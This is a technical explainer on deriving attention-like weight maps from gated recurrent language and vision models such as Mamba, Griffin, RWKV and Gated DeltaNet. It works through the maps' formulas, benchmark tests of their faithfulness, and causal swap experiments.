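When a question is about a dictionary entry, the reader's attention weights are a good guide to where the model found the value. When Zeng and colleagues redirected the query, the weights and the answer moved to the new entry together. But the weights do not show why the model chose that entry. The dictionary and the question stayed the same, and the difference came from the recurrent layers.

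A low attention weight in one layer is also weak evidence that the model didn't use a fact. After the recurrent block was removed, a heat map of the original reader would have shown almost no attention to the entry that supplied the answer. An experimenter would have had to check the later attention layers to find where the model read that entry.

Properties of the whole answer, such as its language, are harder to explain from attention. If a Qwen3.5 model answers a dictionary question in French, its attention map may correctly show which entry it used and may also highlight the instruction to answer in French. But the swap experiments suggest that the language comes mainly from the recurrent state. A developer investigating why the model used the wrong language would need to examine or replace that state, because the attention weight on the instruction could look normal.

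## Attention maps computed from gated recurrent models

Recurrent layers, like attention, move information between positions. For today's gated recurrent layers, researchers can calculate how much each output depends on each earlier input. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) did this for Mamba in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. The resulting grid of weights looks much like an attention map, and there are the same doubts about whether it explains the model's behaviour.

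### Unrolling a Mamba layer

A Mamba layer treats each entry of its input vectors as a separate channel with a small memory of its own. Suppose the memory of one channel is a single number h. At position t, the layer multiplies the memory by a keep factor aₜ, adds the new input xₜ times a write factor bₜ, and multiplies the result by a read factor cₜ to get the output:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

yₜ = cₜhₜ

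The layer computes all three factors from the text, and the keep factor is between 0 and 1. Substituting the first equation into itself removes the memory. The third output, for example, is

y₃ = c₃a₃a₂b₁x₁ + c₃a₃b₂x₂ + c₃b₃x₃

In general, the output at position i gives the input at an earlier position j the weight

wᵢⱼ = cᵢ × (aᵢ × … × aⱼ₊₁) × bⱼ

Take keep factors of 0.5 at the second position and 0.8 at the third, write factors of 1, −1 and 0.5, and read factors of 1, 2 and 1. The weights are then:

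| Output | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −2 | – | −1 |
| Third | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the inputs are 3, 1 and 2, the recurrence produces memories of 3, 0.5 and 1.4, so the third output is 1.4. The last row of the table gives the same answer, 0.4 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4. The calculation is exact, although the model never builds the grid. A real channel has several memory entries, and their weights are added together.

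The grid is informative about a particular text only because Mamba's factors depend on that text. Ali and colleagues show that in several earlier recurrent layers of this family, such as S4, the factors are fixed after training, so the grid is no more informative about a particular text than a fixed attention head is.

### How these weights differ from softmax weights

The rows of the grid need not sum to 1, so unlike a softmax head, a channel can give every position a weight near zero when none is relevant.

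Weights can also be negative, but this doesn't solve the sign problem of ordinary attention maps, because the inputs have signs too. In the example, the second input has a weight of −0.8 and lowers the third output, but it would raise the output if its value were −1 instead of 1. Ali and colleagues also plot absolute values, so their pictures of the grids do not show the signs.

A softmax score compares two positions directly, but a Mamba weight also depends on every position in between. If the keep factor at the third position were 0, the first two inputs would have no effect on the third output, whatever they contained.

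The largest practical difference from transformers is the number of grids. A tiny vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a transformer of similar size has 3 heads. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) gives the example of a 370-million-parameter language model with 48 layers and 1,024 channels per layer, which produces 49,152 grids for one text. That is too many to inspect, so researchers average them. Averaging can hide channels that matter, because weights of 0.8 and −0.8 in two channels cancel to zero even if both channels affect the prediction.

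### The gate and the convolution around the recurrence

The recurrence is only part of a Mamba layer. Before it, a short convolution mixes each position with the few before it, and an activation function transforms the result. After it, a gate computed from the current position multiplies each channel's output. The first maps left these parts out. Zimerman and colleagues, the same three researchers, wrote each part as a matrix and multiplied them together:

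whole-layer weights = gate × recurrence × activation × convolution

Leaving out the convolution can give the largest weight to the wrong word. Suppose the convolution in the three-position example adds half of the current input to half of the previous one. The recurrence's second input is then an equal mix of the first two words. If we ignore the activation, including the convolution changes the third row from 0.4, −0.8 and 0.5 to −0.2, −0.15 and 0.25, so the second word's weight goes from the largest in absolute value to the smallest.

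The mixing in trained models is substantial. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) measured it in VideoMamba, a Mamba model that classifies videos. On average across the model's 24 layers, the convolution put only 32% of its weight on the current position and the rest on the three before it.

The gate multiplies a whole row of one channel's grid by the same number, so it can't change the ranking of the positions within that row, but it does determine how much each channel counts in the average. If one channel gives two words weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average gives the words equal weight. With gates of 0.05 and 1, the second word gets about six times the weight of the first.

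### Griffin and RWKV

The same method works for other gated recurrent models. In Griffin, the design behind RecurrentGemma, the keep factor a also sets the scale of what the layer writes:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + √(1 − aₜ²) × gₜxₜ

where gₜ is an input gate between 0 and 1. With a keep factor of 0.8, the layer writes the new input at 0.6 times the gate. The recurrence's own weights are never negative, but their sum is not fixed, and Zimerman and colleagues again multiply them by the surrounding convolution and output gate.

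RWKV comes closest to softmax attention. Its core gives an earlier position j the weight

exp(kⱼ − (i − 1 − j)d) / total

Here kⱼ is a score for the word at j, d is a learned rate of decay with distance, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. The current word gets a learned bonus instead of the decay. A sigmoid gate then scales the row, so the weights of the complete layer no longer sum to 1. The formula slightly simplifies the model by leaving out a step that mixes each word's value with the previous word's.

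### Tests of the maps as explanations

Most of the numerical tests used image classifiers that split a picture into patches and process them like words. The researchers masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. In a second test, they compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects by dividing the area shared by the two regions by the area covered by either.

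The table compares a small vision transformer with a small vision Mamba. "Recurrence only" is the map by Ali and colleagues, and "whole layer" is the one by Zimerman and colleagues. All figures are percentages:

| Test | How layers are combined | Transformer | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important masked first (lower is better) | Average | 20.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
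| | Rollout | 20.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| | With gradients | 15.4 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| Least important masked first (higher is better) | Average | 40.8 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| | Rollout | 43.5 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| | With gradients | 48.1 | 39.6 | 51.3 |
| Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Average | 36.9 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| | Rollout | 47.9 | 51.5 | 58.5 |
| | With gradients | 60.6 | 54.2 | 62.5 |

The whole-layer map beat the recurrence-only map in every row. Both maps describe the same kind of model, so the comparison is fair, and it is good evidence that the parts left out of the recurrence-only map matter.

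The comparison with the transformer is weaker because, as Ali and colleagues warn, these tests can rank explanation methods for one model but can't show that one model is more explainable than another. The recurrence-only figures were lower than the transformer's in most of the masking tests, including those where a lower score is worse, which suggests that Mamba is simply more sensitive to blacked-out patches. Subtracting one masking score from the other removes some of this effect, since a random ranking should give a difference of about zero in any model. For plain averages, the difference is 20 points for the transformer, 17 for the recurrence-only map and 34 for the whole-layer map. The whole-layer maps therefore seem at least as informative as the transformer's attention, though the size of the gap still depends partly on each model's accuracy.

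The overlap test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water rather than the boat. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) also measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because it compares maps from Mamba and other vision models with human gaze.

Zimerman and colleagues also removed parts of their formula one at a time. The overlap with the object fell from 62.5% to 62.4% without the activation, 55.8% without the gate and 50.6% without the convolution. The recurrence alone scored 53.2%, higher than the map that lacked only the convolution, so adding missing parts to an incomplete map doesn't always improve it.

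The evidence on text is more limited. On science questions answered by two Mamba language models, the whole-layer maps scored about 2% better than the earlier maps when the test restored important words first, and 10% to 13% better when it removed unimportant words first. (These gains assume the directions of improvement given in the paper's text, which the results caption reverses.) RWKV's maps did about as well as those of Mamba and BERT on film reviews. For Griffin, the paper shows only pictures of the grids.

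Zimerman and colleagues also used map-based explanations from a 790-million-parameter Mamba model to improve the prompts for larger ones. On a test of sarcasm, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 44.5% with ordinary prompts, 53.1% with prompts based on the recurrence-only maps and 56.2% with those based on the whole-layer maps. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with frozen LSTM weights, this is evidence that the maps are useful but doesn't show that they are faithful.

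### Copying, where the right answer is known

Pitorro and Treviso tested attention maps on Mamba models trained to copy strings. Each letter of the copy has one correct source, so they could check whether the maps ranked that source highly. Their method, LaTIM, follows each input through the convolution, recurrence, gate and output matrix, then measures the vector that input adds. This measures each input's contribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for transformers.

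| Map | Average precision, Mamba-1 | Average precision, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence only | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Recurrence with gradients | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, length of contribution | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, effect on the layer's output | 0.47 | 0.71 |

LaTIM did better on both models, by a wide margin on Mamba-2. Pitorro and Treviso did not compare it with the whole-layer maps, so the results don't show whether measuring contributions helps beyond including the missing parts. The test may also penalise faithful maps. If a model uses the last few letters it wrote to find its place, its output depends on those letters, but the test counts only the copied letter as correct.

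LaTIM is exact only for a version of Mamba without the activation function. In the standard version, the activation acts on a mix of several inputs, and its effect can't be divided among them exactly.

### Position in long sequences

Storing complete grids becomes impractical for long inputs. Trędowicz and colleagues calculate that a 16-frame video, with 3,137 positions, would require 56 GB for the grids of one VideoMamba layer and 1.3 TB for those of the whole model. Their method, READ, computes only the row for the position that the classifier uses, then estimates each input's effect on the predicted class.

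They also found that position alone can produce a striking map. If the keep factor is always 0.8, an input ten steps back has 11% of its original influence. VideoMamba's backward scan reaches the first frame last, just before the classifier reads the memory, so that frame's influence has decayed least. MambaLRP, a method that traces relevance backwards through the network by fixed rules, gave the first frame the highest score in 67% of clips from one dataset. READ did so in 28%, compared with 6% expected by chance.

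This pattern may be accurate, since a model may depend more on its most recent input. But on clips of pure noise, MambaLRP's scores still fell steadily from the first frame to the last (a correlation of −0.72 on another dataset, against 0.07 for READ). Like the constant heads in RoBERTa, such a pattern provides little information about any particular input.

READ was slightly better than MambaLRP at identifying the important frames on two of three datasets, but worse on all three at identifying the important regions within frames.

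### Gated DeltaNet and hybrid models

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, has a grid of weights too. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, give its equations. The layer stores values under keys, and before it writes a new value it subtracts part of what the memory already holds under that key. Multiplying out the equations gives one weight per head for each pair of positions:

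wᵢⱼ = βⱼ qᵢ · (Pᵢ … Pⱼ₊₁ kⱼ), where Pₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)

The query is q, the key is k, α is the keep factor, β is the write strength, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a story puts Sandra in the garden and later in the kitchen, and the layer writes both places under the same key of length 1. If nothing decays, β is 0.5 and the query equals the key, "garden" has a weight of 0.25 and "kitchen" 0.5. If β is 1 instead, the weights are 0 and 1, because "kitchen" has overwritten "garden". These weights still leave out the normalisation and the output gate that follow, much as the first Mamba maps did.

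Liang and colleagues measure each context token's influence without using such a grid. They replace the context tokens with end-of-text markers, measure how much the probability of a fixed response changes, and divide that change among the tokens by working back through every attention and recurrent layer. In a hybrid model, this means they don't have to decide how to combine an attention map with a recurrent map. In a deletion test on Qwen3.5-9B, the method ranked tokens better than an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks. On questions that require combining facts, it found all the supporting sentences in 96% of cases, compared with 58% for FlashTrace.

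The scores always add up to the measured change, but this doesn't make each token's share correct. For example, when an attention weight and a value change together, the method splits their joint effect equally by convention. The deletion test is better evidence, and it would apply just as well to a pure transformer.

### Causal tests for any weight matrix

Attention is therefore not the only source of a readable grid of weights. Zimerman and colleagues point out that a matrix can approximate the mixing in any network, and they reserve the name "attention" for matrices that depend on the input. Having such a matrix isn't what makes attention an explanation. In recurrent models and transformers alike, a researcher has to change the weights to find out whether the prediction depends on them. Testing whether the highlighted words matter requires changing the words themselves.

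Trędowicz and colleagues processed one video with VideoMamba while replacing parts of the model's computation with values saved from another video. When they replaced only the gate, the model predicted the other video's class in 88% of pairs on one dataset and 92% on another. When they replaced all the factors that make up the recurrence's grid, it did so in 2% and 0%, no more often than with no replacement.

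Replacing the grid reduced the outputs' correlation with the original outputs from 1.00 to 0.26 and 0.32. The model therefore needed weights that suited the video, but those weights did not carry the predicted class. The gate did, which is less surprising because it has a separate value for every channel at every position and can contain much of what the video shows. The experiment used only 40 pairs per dataset and one architecture, and Trędowicz and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for Mamba in general. For this model, though, a heat map of the recurrence would show where information came from but omit most of what determined the class.
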